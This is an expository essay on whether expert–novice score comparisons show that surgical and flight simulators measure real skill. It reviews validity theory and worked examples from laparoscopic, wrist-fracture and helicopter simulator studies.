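# Expert–novice comparisons as evidence that simulation-based skill tests are valid

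## What validity evidence is and where expert–novice comparisons fit

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) introduces medical educators to the study of test validity through the case of a first-year resident, a doctor at the start of specialist training, who is learning lumbar puncture. In this procedure, a doctor passes a needle between two vertebrae of the lower back to draw off spinal fluid. The resident has practised on a model of the back while a physician scored her against a checklist. Her supervisor must now decide whether she may attempt the procedure on a real patient with someone standing by.

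A supervisor who tests a resident on a model wants to know how the resident will do with a patient, and the score is useful only to the extent that it indicates this. Validity evidence is any information that bears on whether it does. Makers of surgical and flight simulators have long relied on one kind, the expert–novice comparison, which tests whether people with more training or experience score higher than people with less. The reasoning is that if senior doctors beat medical students on the model, the model must measure skill. Methodologists reply that senior doctors differ from students in many ways besides the intended skill. The same dispute arises wherever researchers use safe exercises to stand in for steps of a biological or cyber attack and then want to know what the scores imply about a real one.

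### Construct, criterion and reliability

A construct is the unobserved quality that a score should reflect. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Skill has to be postulated because nobody sees it directly; the physician sees a needle go in and ticks a box. In the supervisor's case, the construct is skill at lumbar puncture. Knowing when a patient needs one is a different construct, which a multiple-choice paper would test better than a model of the back.

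A criterion is an independent measure of the real performance that the score should indicate. For lumbar puncture, it might be supervisors' ratings on the ward or a record of harm to patients. Criteria can be flawed too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and they doubt that such a rating deserves more trust than the test it is meant to check. People can even come to trust a test more than its criterion. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch, but now they trust the thermometer when the two differ.

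Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people and not error:

reliability = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + error variance)

If checklist scores in one group of residents have a variance of 100, with 80 from lasting differences between residents and 20 from error, such as a lenient rater or a lucky pass of the needle, reliability is 0.8. If the same checklist is given to residents who are much more alike, so that lasting differences contribute only 20 while error stays at 20, reliability drops to 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Cook and Hatala note that reliability is typically lower in more homogeneous groups. Even when reliability is high, the lasting differences could be in something other than the intended skill, such as tidiness.

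### Validity belongs to a use of scores

Validity belongs to the inferences people draw from test scores, though researchers often describe a simulator itself as "validated". Measurement theorists have rejected that usage since at least the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable, and its results are associated with prostate cancer. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because the level is often raised when there is no cancer and the biopsies that follow do harm. The same test remains useful for monitoring men already diagnosed with and treated for prostate cancer.

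In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that validity should not cover the use of a score, because the term has come to combine two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what its makers intend, and whether a given use of it is defensible. An expert–novice comparison can provide evidence, at most, about what a score means. Whether the supervisor should act on the score also depends on how much a mistake would harm the patient, which a comparison of group means does not measure.

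### Three ways of sorting the evidence

Older textbooks divided validity into content, criterion and construct validity. Content validity is how fairly the tasks sample the domain, so a lumbar puncture checklist that left out sterile technique would have weaker content validity. Criterion validity is the correlation between test scores and another measure, called the criterion. Psychologists called it concurrent when they took both measures at about the same time and predictive when they measured the criterion later. A hospital could study predictive validity by testing residents and then recording how their first lumbar punctures on the wards went.

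In the older division of validity, construct validity was for cases in which no definitive criterion existed. Investigators instead asked whether scores behaved as a theory of the construct predicted. Cook and Hatala place the expert–novice comparison in this category, which makes it a fallback for when there is no such criterion. This justification is weak for lumbar puncture, because a hospital can observe punctures on patients, although that takes more trouble than recruiting senior clinicians and students.

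Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the threefold division fragmented and incomplete. He held that all the evidence feeds a single judgement about what scores mean and what follows from acting on them. Cook and Hatala credit his earlier work of 1989 with the list of five sources of evidence that the American testing standards adopted in 1999. For the lumbar puncture checklist they come out roughly as follows:

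- Content: where the items came from, and whether they cover the procedure.
- Response process: whether the ticks match what the resident did. A badly trained rater or a blurred video spoils this.
- Internal structure: whether the items hang together and whether two raters agree.
- Relationships with other variables: how scores go with anything outside the test, such as ward ratings or years of training.
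- Consequences: what the testing does to residents and patients, good or bad.

An expert–novice comparison is evidence of relationships to other variables. A correlation with performance on real patients falls in the same category, though it is a much more demanding test. A report of "relationships" evidence, without further detail, could mean either.

In 1995, Messick listed six aspects of validity rather than five sources. The additional one is whether scores generalize across tasks, occasions and raters. He also named two ways any test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up reliable differences in something else, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A lumbar puncture score that partly reflects familiarity with one brand of model has the second fault. Messick suggested comparing the strategies experts and novices use to solve problems.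 This is more informative than comparing their mean scores because it bears on how people arrive at their answers. He thought direct study of the processes behind test responses might be the most illuminating evidence.

Neither list helps much in deciding which evidence to collect first. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, addressed this by tracing a score from the performance to the decision and identifying four inferences along the way, each of which involves an assumption. Cook and Hatala work through all four for the lumbar puncture checklist, which other researchers had already published.

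| Inference | What the supervisor assumes | Evidence she would want | What earlier studies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The checklist turns the observed performance into a fair number | Relevant items, raters who understand the list, similar scores from video and live viewing | Items from a formal task analysis and expert consensus |
| Generalization | One performance stands for how the resident does in the test setting overall | Enough punctures on models of varied build, agreement between raters and between performances | Good agreement between raters |
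| Extrapolation | Performance in the test carries over to patients | Correlation with procedure logs, adverse events or supervisors' ratings | Higher scores for more experienced residents, higher scores after training, and important errors found when raters used the list on real punctures |
| Decision | Acting on the score does more good than harm | Residents who feel better prepared, fewer complications the following year | A count of the practice attempts that trainees needed to reach competence on the model |

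Generalization and extrapolation are easily confused. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015), an article from Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes them using Kane's term "universe of generalisation", meaning the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included. Generalization is inferring from one simulated puncture how someone would perform on all the simulated punctures the hospital could have set, while extrapolation is inferring from there how they would perform on a real patient, who may be frightened and not lie still.

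Cook and Hatala classify the expert–novice comparison as extrapolation evidence, which is a little odd because both groups are tested on the model, not on patients. The result applies to real punctures only if the more experienced residents are also better at those. That assumption is plausible, but the study does not test it. Perhaps for that reason, they call the higher scores of experienced residents "limited" extrapolation evidence, and they note the lack of direct comparisons between simulated and real performance as a gap.

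They still judge the checklist good enough for the supervisor's purpose, and plan to correlate its scores with ratings of punctures at work. They then consider using the same checklist to help certify neurologists, who will go on to do lumbar punctures alone and on all sorts of patients. The same studies would not be enough for that decision. The examiners would also need a wider range of simulated patients, a closer link between scores and real performance, and evidence that a pass mark separates competent from incompetent candidates.

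### The original statement on group differences

Cronbach and Meehl gave the argument from group differences its classic statement in 1955, listing it first among the methods of construct validation. If an investigator's understanding of the construct leads him to expect two groups to differ on the test, he can check whether they do. As an example, they cited a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church that Thurstone and Chave had developed and given to church members and to people who did not attend. The two groups scored differently. Attendance was not the criterion, because the questionnaire was meant to measure attitudes, but a failure to find a difference would have "seriously challenged the test".

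Cronbach and Meehl expected test scores to match group membership only loosely. On a test of attitudes toward the church, some church members are lukewarm and some non-attenders sympathetic, so the groups' scores should overlap, and too close a match would suggest a problem with the test. Similarly, they wrote that an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school would surely be suspect. The same reasoning applies to simulators. Some junior doctors are skilled and some senior ones are out of practice, so a score that separates every senior from every junior may be measuring seniority rather than skill.

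Cronbach and Meehl treated a result of this kind as one prediction from a whole theory. They called the theory a nomological network, meaning the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. In an invented example, test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition, so the investigator collects more evidence. X correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Mean scores fall in order across four diagnosed groups, from patients with anxiety states, through those with reactive depression and normal people, to psychopathic personalities. X has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims. The ordering of the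 four groups is a group difference, like one between experts and novices, and it supports the anxiety interpretation, but it is the negligible correlations that rule out ambition.

They also did not consider a statistically significant result sufficient. Rejecting the hypothesis of no difference "does not finish the job", because the task is to state how far the test measures the construct. Researchers can occasionally estimate this numerically. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16 per cent, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates .60 with performance on laboratory problems that require some creativity, then .60², or 36 per cent, is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. The true share would lie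 somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. A report that experts significantly outscored novices gives neither bound.

Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations when a prediction fails. If experienced residents had scored no higher on the lumbar puncture checklist, the checklist might not measure the skill, the theory might be wrong because experience does little to improve performance of this procedure, or the study might have been flawed, for example by including too few residents.

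### What counts as a known-groups comparison

A known-groups comparison tests whether scores differ between groups that investigators already believe differ in the trait being measured. Strokengine's *Known groups method*, a reference page for clinicians, gives a simple example in which people known not to be depressed should score lower on a depression scale than people known to be depressed. The groups may also differ only in how much of the trait they have. This is usually true of expert–novice comparisons, since novices nearly always have some skill. Expert–novice comparisons are the most common form of known-groups comparison.

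In an expert–novice comparison, the investigator groups people by something other than the test, such as job title or number of procedures done, and assumes that this grouping reflects the construct. The investigator then compares the groups' scores, usually their means. Of the 417 studies of simulation-based assessment that Cook, Hatala and colleagues reviewed, 306 (73 per cent) reported an expert–novice comparison, and 138 of those offered no other validity evidence. Cook and Hatala consider the comparison weak support for validity when the groups differ as expected, because too many other differences between the groups could produce the same gap.

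Correlation with a criterion is a different design. It needs two measures on every person, the test score and a separate record of real performance, and tests whether people who do better on one also do better on the other. Years of training can't serve as that record, because two residents with identical training histories can differ a good deal at the bedside. Only 128 of the 417 studies (31 per cent) related scores to any separate measure, let alone to performance on patients.

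Studies of improvement after training differ in that they usually test the same people before and after a course. This removes some rival explanations, since a resident's schooling and general ability are the same on both occasions, but it adds the possibility that the course only taught people to do the test. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, a test whose scores rise with coaching is a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if coaching improves only test-taking, the test is a poor measure. Residents who score higher after an afternoon on the model may have become better at lumbar puncture or only at using the model, and someone has to watch them with patients to find out which.

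## How the comparison has been used for surgical and flight simulators

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and follows their tips on a screen. The surgeon has to judge depth from a flat picture and coordinate both hands without looking at them. Trainees need a lot of practice to do this, and hospitals prefer that they not practice on patients. Simulators range from a box with real instruments, at about $500, to virtual-reality machines at $50,000 or more. The computerized ones also score the trainee, for example by timing an exercise or counting how often an instrument bumps into something. To test whether these scores reflected surgical skill, researchers gave the exercises to surgeons and beginners and compared the results.

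### How "construct valid" got its surgical meaning

Older textbooks listed several kinds of evidence under construct validity. Cook and Hatala give four examples: correlation with another measure of the same construct, factor analysis (a statistical method for finding which items in a test vary together), change or stability over time, and expert–novice comparisons. Researchers in surgical simulation used the term "construct validity" for one of these, the expert–novice comparison.

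The titles of papers on early laparoscopic simulators give some idea of how this happened. In 2004, Gallagher and colleagues wrote about the "discriminative validity" of the MIST-VR (Minimally Invasive Surgical Trainer in Virtual Reality). A year later, Maithel and colleagues assessed the "construct and face validity" of the same machine and two others. In 2007, Mathis and Wiegmann published *Construct validation of a laparoscopic surgical simulator*. De Witte, Barnouin and colleagues (2021), in *A haptic laparoscopic trainer based on affine velocity analysis*, cite the 2004 and 2007 papers together as precedents for comparing experts with novices, so they evidently took "discriminative validity" and "construct validation" to be names for the same procedure.

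Face validity, a term usually paired with construct validity, is users' opinion of whether a simulator seems realistic. Cook and Hatala discourage the term, and compare judging a test by its appearance to judging a car's speed by its colour. When a paper claimed both face and construct validity for a simulator, the claim was often that surgeons liked it and did better on it than beginners.

Cronbach and Meehl treated a difference between groups as one prediction among many. The surgical convention leaves out much of their idea. Researchers who follow it need no theory beyond the belief that surgeons improve with experience, and they do not have to show that the score is unrelated to anything else.

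### One laparoscopic trainer, step by step

De Witte and colleagues built a surgical trainer for about $2,500 and tested it by comparing experts with novices. The user holds two real surgical instruments that extend under a cover, where motors push back on them. A monitor shows virtual tools moving among three-dimensional obstacles. In one exercise, the user steers a tool past five obstacles with the dominant hand while keeping the other hand still. In the other exercise, the user works with both hands at once, and the non-dominant hand has to open gates so that the tool in the dominant hand can pass.

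De Witte and colleagues sorted people by the number of operations they had performed. The 17 experts had each done more than 100 as main operator, and the 12 intermediates had done between 5 and 20. Another 28 were interns who could suture and tie knots and had watched laparoscopic operations but never performed one. The remaining 20 had no medical training. They then had everyone do each exercise only once, because beginners learn fast at the start, which could have affected the comparison.

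The computer recorded the time taken, the number of collisions and a new measure, affine velocity, which is the speed of the instrument tip adjusted for how sharply its path bends and twists. The mean times and collisions were as follows.

| Group | Time, one hand (seconds) | Collisions, one hand | Time, both hands (seconds) | Collisions, both hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 experts | 82.4 | 9.4 | 109.5 | 17.7 |
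| 12 intermediates | 81.5 | 8.8 | 107.1 | 19.6 |
| 28 interns | 122.3 | 17.3 | 147.3 | 23.3 |
| 20 people without medical training | 156.8 | 24.5 | 188.1 | 37.5 |

De Witte and colleagues write that if experts do better than novices, this should indicate that "successful performance on the simulator requires surgical expertise".

How well the figures support that depends on which groups are compared. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For time on the one-handed exercise, *d* is about 1.8 between the experts and the people without medical training, which is very large, and about 0.95 between the experts and the interns. Between the experts and the intermediates it is only 0.04, and contrary to expectation, the intermediates were slightly faster. All three comparisons use the same simulator and the same experts, but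 a study that recruited only surgeons would have found almost no difference in time on this exercise.

De Witte and colleagues consider the tie between experts and intermediates a good sign because they built the trainer for basic skills, both groups had real operating experience, and people improve quickly at first and then level off. These reasons are reasonable, but they support a weaker inference than the one they began with. If a surgeon who has done five operations does as well as one who has done a hundred, then success on the simulator requires some laparoscopic experience, or something that comes with it, but not much expertise. Their statement that the simulator "discriminated among four expertise levels" is also hard to reconcile with the table. Even the interns and the people without medical training did not differ significantly in time or collisions on the one-handed exercise.

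On the one-handed exercise, affine velocity averaged 0.023 metres per second for experts, 0.022 for intermediates, 0.026 for interns and 0.030 for people without medical training. De Witte and colleagues count lower values as better performance, although they had not stated beforehand which direction they expected. It is clear in advance which scores are better for time and collisions, but with a new measure of movement, researchers may be tempted to let the experts' results decide. If they do, any difference between experts and novices will count in the experts' favour, and the comparison can fail only by finding no difference.

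The remaining evidence for the trainer is thin. Five of the experts repeated the exercises at least a month later, and De Witte and colleagues report a correlation of .89 between the two sessions for time and collisions. With five people, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about .04 to .99. The surgeons and interns also rated the simulator at roughly 7.5 out of 10 on a 25-item questionnaire. De Witte and colleagues present these ratings as evidence of content, though much of it is closer to what Cook and Hatala would call face validity.

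### A wrist-fracture simulator in 2026

Simulator studies have improved since the MIST-VR. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (Jacobsen, Ghidinelli and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful current practice. The simulator is for fixing a distal radius fracture (a break near the wrist in one of the two forearm bones) with a metal plate and screws. The user wears a headset and holds a controller in each hand. Jacobsen and colleagues complain that manufacturers often invent their own scoring rules and don't explain them. They took theirs from an international panel of surgeons, who had answered repeated rounds of questions until they agreed on what counts as a good operation. This produced 32 measures, each worth up to 100 points.

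The novices were 12 orthopaedic residents in their first year of specialization who had typically done one such operation under supervision. The 11 surgeons had each performed or supervised at least 75. None had used the simulator before, so everyone had a standard introduction and a warm-up, which took 21 minutes on average in both groups. Each person then did one operation.

The surgeons did significantly better on nine of the 32 measures, and the residents did significantly better on one. Jacobsen and colleagues removed that measure, averaged the other 31 into a total score, and compared the groups again. The residents averaged −1.6 points and the surgeons 61.9, an effect size (*d*) of 4.2. All the surgeons scored above a pass mark of 34, and all the residents scored below it.

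Jacobsen and colleagues removed one measure, the distance from the screws to the fracture lines, on which residents did better than surgeons. After reviewing the recordings, they offered a plausible explanation. Residents tended to place the plate nearer the wrist, which happened to keep the screws away from the fracture. Surgeons would normally feel a fracture line with the instruments, but the simulator gives no such feedback, and a misplaced screw does not make the simulated bone come apart. So the measure probably did reflect a fault in the simulator. But they judged it irrelevant to the construct because the novices had done better on it, and they did not look for similar faults in the measures on which the surgeons did better. They used the group comparison to choose the items, then used it again on the same 23 people to show that the chosen items work.

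Adding the measure back, using the published means, lowers the residents' average to about −14 and the surgeons' to about 39. The surgeons still score much higher, but the gap shrinks from 63.5 points to about 53.

The scoring rule had a bigger effect. Jacobsen and colleagues say that all measures contribute equally because each counts once in the average, but no measure can go above 100, while some can fall hundreds of points below zero. Two measures record whether the user drilled through the far surface of the bone and how far the screw tips ended up from it. The residents averaged −408 and −526 on these, and the surgeons −36 and −3. These two measures account for about 29 of the 63.5 points in the gap between the groups, or 45 per cent. That weight may be appropriate, since controlling a drill is a real surgical skill. But it makes the total score for "technical competence" depend heavily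 on one part of the operation, and the size of *d* does not show this.

Some familiar measures did not separate the groups. The surgeons took 28.6 minutes on average and the residents 35.5, and the surgeons took more X-ray images, 86 against 64, but neither difference was significant with so few people. Jacobsen and colleagues sensibly argue that speed means little without quality, and that surgeons should not take fewer images if doing so would be worse for the patient. However, older simulators often used exactly these measures as their scores. If this one had done so, the expert–novice comparison would have found no significant difference, even with the same surgeons performing the same operation.

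Jacobsen and colleagues organize their evidence under Messick's five sources and conclude that they have covered all five. They classify the difference between the groups as evidence of relationships with other variables. As evidence of consequences, they report that the pass mark separated surgeons from residents. But they had set the pass mark where the two groups' score distributions cross, so this repeats the same comparison. In Messick's sense, consequences would be what happens to residents who pass or fail, and to their patients. Jacobsen and colleagues expect the right pass mark to be higher once surgeons have had time to get used to the simulator, and they leave transfer to the operating theatre to future studies.

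### Why researchers keep choosing it

Nearly three-quarters of the simulation studies in the review mentioned earlier made an expert–novice comparison, in large part because these comparisons are easy to run. The wrist study needed 23 people for about an hour each. Nobody had to operate on a patient, observe an operation or follow anyone up. De Witte and colleagues report that their experiment did not require approval from an ethics board.

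The other attraction is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For an 80 per cent chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

with a few more when the groups are very small. Jacobsen and colleagues put the effect size in earlier orthopaedic simulator studies at about 1.9. The formula gives between four and five people per group, and the correction for small samples raises that to six. A moderate difference, with a *d* of 0.5, would take 64 per group. Suppose instead that an investigator wanted to correlate simulator scores with ratings of real operations, and that the true correlation was .3. She would need about 85 surgeons, and someone would have to watch all of them operate.

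Any surgical department can find twelve volunteers and an afternoon or two to test them. But the statistical power of such a small study comes from the choice of groups, as it did with the laparoscopic trainer. Investigators can raise the effect size *d* by recruiting more experienced experts and less experienced novices, without changing the test.

### Reverse transfer of training

Aviation researchers arrived at a similar design while trying to answer a different question. Armed forces and airlines want to know whether simulator hours can replace aircraft hours, which are much more expensive. In *Training Effectiveness Assessment*, Cross, a behavioural researcher who worked on Army simulators, reports that an hour in the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter cost $1,424 at the time, and an hour in its simulator cost $338. The direct test is to train some pilots in the simulator first and see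 whether they then need less time in the aircraft. Cross warns that such an experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the researcher may discover at the end that the simulator was not working properly. The experiment can also harm the trainees if the simulator teaches them habits that are wrong in the air.

Reverse transfer of training, which Cross calls backward transfer, avoids this by having pilots who can already fly the aircraft try the new simulator, so nobody's training depends on the result. If the simulator demands the same skills as the aircraft, the pilots should be able to fly it straight away. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the simulator.

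In *Training Effectiveness and Validation of a VR HMD-based Simulator*, Kirollos and Merchant (2024) trace the expert–novice comparison to *Fidelity of Simulation*, a 1980 report by AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. AGARD had brought together engineers, psychologists and physiologists to work out how closely a simulator needs to resemble an aircraft. Kirollos and Merchant take two drawbacks of the comparison from the report. Experts may have so much general knowledge that they adapt easily to a simulator even where it differs from the aircraft, so a poor simulator could pass. The simulator may also be too advanced for novices, which would make comparing them with experts a poor way to judge it.

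In Cross's five-step procedure, the researcher picks pilots with long experience of the aircraft and little or none of simulators, grades them on each manoeuvre in the aircraft, grades them on the same manoeuvres in the simulator, compares the two sets of grades, and asks the pilots what went wrong. Cross would count at most the first three attempts in the simulator, because experienced pilots adapt quickly even to large differences between it and the aircraft, and after a few tries their scores reflect what they have learned about the simulator. This limit partly addresses AGARD's worry about adaptable experts.

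These steps don't involve novices. They compare each pilot's flying in the simulator with the same pilot's flying in the aircraft, using the aircraft grade as a criterion. This design is more demanding than the surgical comparison, which doesn't require anyone to show skill outside the simulator. However, Cross says that researchers can save money by leaving out the aircraft grades, which he found useful but not essential. They then have to assume that the pilots are skilled, as researchers do with surgeons in the surgical comparison.

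### Helicopter instructors who failed in the simulator

A simulator can clearly fail this kind of comparison. *Effectiveness of the AH-1 Flight and Weapons Simulator* (McAnulty, 1992) summarizes a study of the US Army's simulator for the AH-1 attack helicopter, reported in *Backward transfer and skill acquisition in the AH-1 Flight and Weapons Simulator* (Kaempf, Cross and Blackwell, 1989). Sixteen instructor pilots performed eight emergency manoeuvres once each in the helicopter, and then the same eight in the simulator, while senior instructors graded them. The graders rated 82 per cent of the attempts in the helicopter satisfactory, but 82 per cent of those in the simulator unsatisfactory.

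Cross reports ratings on a scale from 1, which meant a crash or a hard landing, to 7, the standard expected of an average instructor. One of the manoeuvres was autorotation, which is landing without engine power while air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. Most of the instructors did standard autorotations very well in the helicopter, but none of them scored above 1 in the simulator. The manoeuvres that went best in the helicopter were also not the ones that went best in the simulator.

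The instructors' explanations were unusually consistent. All of them said that the picture blurred near the ground, and 94 per cent could not judge their height there. Three-quarters complained that the simulator responded unrealistically to the collective, the lever that makes the helicopter climb or descend. Cross finds the complaints about the picture credible because the simulator filmed its scenery with a camera moving over a model landscape, and tests had shown that such cameras focus badly close to the model.

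In a second experiment, Kaempf and colleagues had 40 qualified Army aviators, who already flew the helicopter for a living, repeat a set of manoeuvres ten times each in the simulator. The aviators improved slowly with practice on all but four of the emergency landings. From the learning curves, Kaempf and colleagues predicted that such pilots would need between 9 and 28 repetitions to reach a satisfactory standard, depending on the manoeuvre and the seat.

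The kind of expert–novice comparison used for surgical simulators might have missed the flight simulator's fault. If Kaempf and colleagues had compared the instructors with student pilots in the simulator, the instructors could well have done better, since even a pilot who fails most of his landings may crash less badly than a beginner. A significant difference between the groups would then have counted as evidence for the simulator's validity. The researchers found the fault because they looked at how well the instructors flew the simulator in absolute terms and knew how well they flew the real aircraft.

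### Validating a device and validating a score

Training in the AH-1 simulator carried over to emergency landings in the helicopter better than Kaempf and colleagues had predicted. They expected poor transfer, but according to McAnulty, a later experiment found that pilots who trained in the simulator first needed about half as many hours in the helicopter to regain proficiency.

So the simulator was of some use for training, although it gave a badly misleading picture of what instructors could do. A simulator is useful for training if practice on it improves people's flying, even if its scores don't indicate how well they already fly. A test can also measure skill without teaching it. For example, a written exam on emergency procedures might rank pilots quite accurately, but taking it repeatedly would not teach anyone to land.

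Researchers studying simulators often treat the two claims as one, and use a difference in scores to argue that the simulator is good for training. Even those who use reverse transfer have been cautious about that step. McAnulty writes that when experienced aviators succeed in a simulator, training in it "probably, although not necessarily" carries over to the aircraft. Cross intends the design to find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and explicitly does not propose it as a way to predict how well training will transfer.

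### Canadian instructors and students

Kirollos and Merchant combined reverse transfer with an expert–novice comparison. They tested a virtual-reality simulator of the Harvard II, a Royal Canadian Air Force training aircraft. The task was part of the overhead break, a manoeuvre in which the pilot flies over the airfield and loses speed in a tight turn before landing. The 14 experts were instructor pilots with at least 100 hours in the Harvard II (989 on average). The 9 novices were student pilots who had finished ground school, had at most five hours of simulator experience, and had never flown the aircraft. Everyone performed the manoeuvre seven times, and an evaluator scored each attempt from 1 to 5.

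The experts scored significantly higher on all seven attempts. Both groups improved with practice, but at different rates. Kirollos and Merchant take the experts' high scores as partial validation of the simulator and the novices' improvement as evidence that it trains people effectively.

The grading is the study's weak point. Ten instructor pilots served as evaluators, and Kirollos and Merchant report no attempt to hide from them who was an expert. Hiding it would probably have been difficult, since the evaluator gave each novice a refresher briefing at the start. An evaluator who knows that the pilot is a fellow instructor may blame a small wobble on the simulator, but count the same wobble as a mistake when a student makes it. The evaluators also gave advice before each attempt when they thought it necessary, although the scale reserved its top mark for pilots who needed no assistance.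 Some of the gap between the groups could therefore have come from the evaluators' expectations rather than the pilots' skill. The surgical simulators described above, by contrast, scored performance by computer.

Results within the expert group hinted that the scores might not track flying skill closely. Instructors with more hours in the Harvard II tended to score higher, but the correlation was only .35 and not significant. This is weak evidence either way, because with 14 pilots a rank correlation has to reach about .54 to be significant, and beyond a few hundred hours extra flying may do little to improve a routine manoeuvre. The instructors who scored highest also tended to rate the simulator as less like the aircraft (a correlation of −.55), which is more puzzling. Kirollos and Merchant suggest that better pilots are less tolerant of differences. That may be right, but it's also possible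 that some instructors were simply good at adapting to an unfamiliar device, which was AGARD's worry in 1980. At least the throttle was unfamiliar, since no working Harvard II throttle was available and the researchers fitted a copy of one from a different aircraft, the A-10.

The experts' own improvement also suggests that their aircraft skill did not fully carry over to the simulator. Their first attempt was significantly worse than all six that followed, and they improved in the simulator over a few minutes, while an evaluator coached them. Even so, they were already ahead of the novices on the early attempts, which are the ones that matter under Cross's rule.

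### Airline pilots' eyes

Researchers in Britain tested a virtual-reality cockpit of the Airbus A320 on 18 airline pilots, whose experience on the A320 ranged from no hours to 7,500. They examined whether performance rose with experience, rather than dividing the pilots into experts and novices. An expert trainer watched recordings of two simulated faults, a rejected take-off and a hydraulic failure, and rated each pilot on such things as knowledge, problem solving and workload management. The ratings were not significantly related to hours on the A320, hours in command, or time since the pilot's last A320 flight.

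The headset also tracked where the pilots looked, and their eye movements did differ with experience. Pilots with more A320 hours moved their gaze around the cockpit in a less random order, with correlations of −.53 and −.62 between hours and randomness in the two faults. On some measures, they also looked at fewer places, for longer. The researchers concluded that the eye movements supported the simulator's construct validity. They thought the ratings had not varied with experience because the scoring system was insensitive and there was only one rater.

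The researchers may be right about the ratings, since a sample of 18 can reliably detect only correlations of about .6 or more. But the eye movements support their conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The researchers had cited earlier aviation studies in which expert pilots made shorter and more frequent fixations, and one in which experts' gaze followed more complex sequences. Their own experienced pilots did the opposite. They suggest that experienced pilots know the cockpit and can search it more efficiently. This is plausible, but so is the explanation for the earlier findings, that experts scan their instruments faster. A difference in either direction between experienced and inexperienced pilots would therefore have fitted one of these explanations.

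In the rejected take-off, pilots with more command hours made smaller eye movements (a correlation of −.52), and the researchers took this as a sign of efficiency. Pilots who had gone longer without flying an A320 also made smaller eye movements (−.58), but the researchers took this as a sign that they were out of practice and had to search for longer. As with affine velocity, the measure can show that people differ but not who is better, because there is no agreement on whether high or low values indicate skill.

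### Captains and graduates

In *The Interconnection between Evaluated and Self-Assessed Performance in Full Flight Simulator Training*, Tuhkala, Heilala and colleagues (2024) gave eight experienced captains and eight recent graduates of airline pilot training two tasks involving a sudden malfunction. The flight instructor's evaluations did not differ significantly between the groups. With eight people per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is about 1.5, so this one could have missed a moderate advantage for the captains.

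The pilots differed more when they talked about what they had done. The graduates had found both tasks easy, and Tuhkala and colleagues judged them overconfident about the risks. The captains were more cautious and discussed what might have gone wrong. The instructor's evaluation may have missed something the captains had learned over the years. Or their caution may have made little difference in the session because, as Tuhkala and colleagues point out, pilots are readier for a malfunction in a simulator than on an actual flight.

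## What a confirmed or a missing difference shows

The expert–novice comparison rests on a short argument. For a test of suturing it runs:

1. Experts suture better than novices.
2. If the test measures suturing skill, experts will therefore outscore novices on it.
3. Experts do outscore novices on it.
4. So the test measures suturing skill.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false, because a test that measures something else could produce the same result. Measles causes a fever, but so do other illnesses, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a fever alone that a patient has measles. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

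Expert–novice comparisons provide better evidence that a test is invalid than that it is valid. If experts suture better than novices, and a test of suturing would show it, then a test on which experts do no better is not measuring suturing. Cook (2015) bases his case against the comparison on this asymmetry in *Much ado about differences*. He concludes that a difference between the groups may be necessary for a validity argument but is never sufficient.

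### One pattern of scores, several explanations

Cook's best-known example is the "grey hair index". Senior physicians tend to have more grey hair than trainees, so a count of grey hairs would separate the two groups, but nobody would use it to measure clinical proficiency. Researchers with a new instrument see only a pattern of numbers, and Cook points out that they cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the instrument measures proficiency in cardiology, proficiency in lung medicine or grey hair. Lung medicine is the more worrying of the two unintended possibilities, because any examiner would notice a test of hair colour, but a cardiology exam that mostly tested knowledge of the lungs might look sensible.

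Cook and Hatala give a surgical example. Suppose that a test meant to measure suturing measures only sterile technique. An investigator who tries it on third-year medical students and senior physicians will most likely find that the physicians do better, and may conclude that the test measures suturing. The mistake is hard to spot because the physicians are also better at suturing.

*Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* describes a checklist that covers only how people scrub, gown and glove before an operation. Reviewers scored videos from a working operating theatre without knowing whom they were watching, and the scores separated novices, intermediates and experts, as intended. The same scores would have separated the groups equally well if someone had labelled them "suturing ability", so the difference alone doesn't show which skill a test measures.

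Researchers studying how doctors think had met this problem earlier. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reviews three decades of attempts to find out what makes an expert diagnostician. Different investigators had attributed expertise to mental scripts of typical illnesses, to decision trees, or to knowledge of how likely each symptom is in each disease. Norman objects that experts probably know more about everything in their field, so showing that they have more of one kind of knowledge is "necessary, but not sufficient" for the claim that this kind is central to expertise.

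Investigators tested one of his examples in an experiment. Doctors often redescribe a patient's complaint in paired abstract terms, such as "recurrent" as opposed to "acute", and several studies had linked this habit to successful diagnosis. When the investigators taught the habit to students, the students used the terms much more, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as those of students who hadn't been taught it. A test that counted such terms might well have separated experts from novices, but teaching students to score higher on it would have done little to help their patients.

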